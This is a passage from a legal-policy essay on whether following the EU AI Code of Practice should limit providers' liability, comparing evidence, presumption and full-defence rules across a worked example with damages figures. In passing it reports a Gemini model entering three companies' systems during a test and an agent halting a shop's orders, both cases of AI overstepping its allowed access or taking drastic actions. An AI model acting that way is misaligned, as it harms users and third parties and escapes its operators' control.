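Rules tend to lag behind technology, which Hadfield and Clark (2026, *Regulatory Markets*) call the "pacing" problem. They also argue that conventional law is badly suited to setting technical requirements for AI. In September 2026, after Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, legal experts were already questioning how far the EU's powers reach (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If following the 2025 Code were a full defence against liability, it could protect a company in 2029 that had ignored four years of better methods.

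The usual answer to the objection that the Code lags behind research is that its "state of the art" requirements change with the research. A presumption could also expire whenever the AI Office updates the text, and a claimant could rebut it by pointing to a newer test. The lag is therefore a strong objection to a full defence but a much weaker one to a presumption.

Providers also helped shape the Code, so reducing liability for those that follow it would let them influence the standard that later protects them. Independent experts had the final say over the text, which answers part of this objection. But the Code lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk, and no independent expert chose the limit of 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions.

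Hadfield and Clark, who works at Anthropic, propose a way around this. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a low accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Companies would have to hire one of these regulators. A provider that met a publicly set limit would have a much better claim to a presumption of care than one that chose its own. Private regulators could compete for customers by being lenient, so the plan depends on governments auditing them well. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a related system of private certification, and an early version would have given certified developers some protection in injury lawsuits.

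Shavell's point about information applies to the AI Office too, and a compliance defence would remove one of companies' main reasons to look for faults the Office has not asked about. Kretschmer and colleagues would instead make liability the main tool for regulating AI and divide it between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. Noto La Diega and Bezerra favour moving towards strict liability, under which rewarding careful conduct would make little sense.

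The remaining objection is that if the company in the example had a full defence to every claim, its users would bear the expected losses of €480,000 a year. The law could instead combine a defence with compulsory insurance or a compensation fund. The losses come to a fifth of a cent for each of the 240 million sessions a year. Either scheme would pay the victims, but it would give the company a reason to fix the fault only if the company's contributions rose with the harm it caused.

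### How each option would change the example

In the table, the home user lives in Germany. The shop is in France and got its agent from a small firm, so it has no contract with the model's provider and can recover lost sales if it proves fault.

| Effect of following the Code | Home user, €83,000 | Shop, €200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wins her defective-product claim | Must prove fault, and the company can still rely on its tests |
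| Evidence of care | Wins | Uncertain, with the Code slightly helping the company |
| Presumption of care in negligence | Wins | Probably loses unless it can prove that the company rejected a cheap safeguard |
| Full defence in negligence only | Wins | Loses |
| Full defence to product liability as well | Loses | Loses |

The first four options leave the home user's result unchanged because her best claim does not depend on fault. A presumption could hurt the shop more. Even the narrower prompts would not have stopped the agent from halting the shop's orders, so the shop would have to show that adding a prompt before such a drastic step would have been a small burden, and it would need the company's records to show this.

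Treating adherence as evidence of care is the best general rule for the Code as it stands. It lets a court give full credit for realistic tests and little for a limit the company chose for itself. Making adherence a full defence would treat both alike, and would protect the company on questions the Code never settled.

A presumption could still make sense for measures that are specific and aimed at the harm in question. The Code's security rules come closest, because they list expected safeguards. Suppose a criminal group of the kind the rules describe steals a model and uses it to attack a hospital. If the provider had every listed safeguard in place and working, a court could reasonably presume that it had protected the model with care. The hospital could rebut that presumption by showing, for example, that the provider had ignored a warning about the weakness the thieves used.
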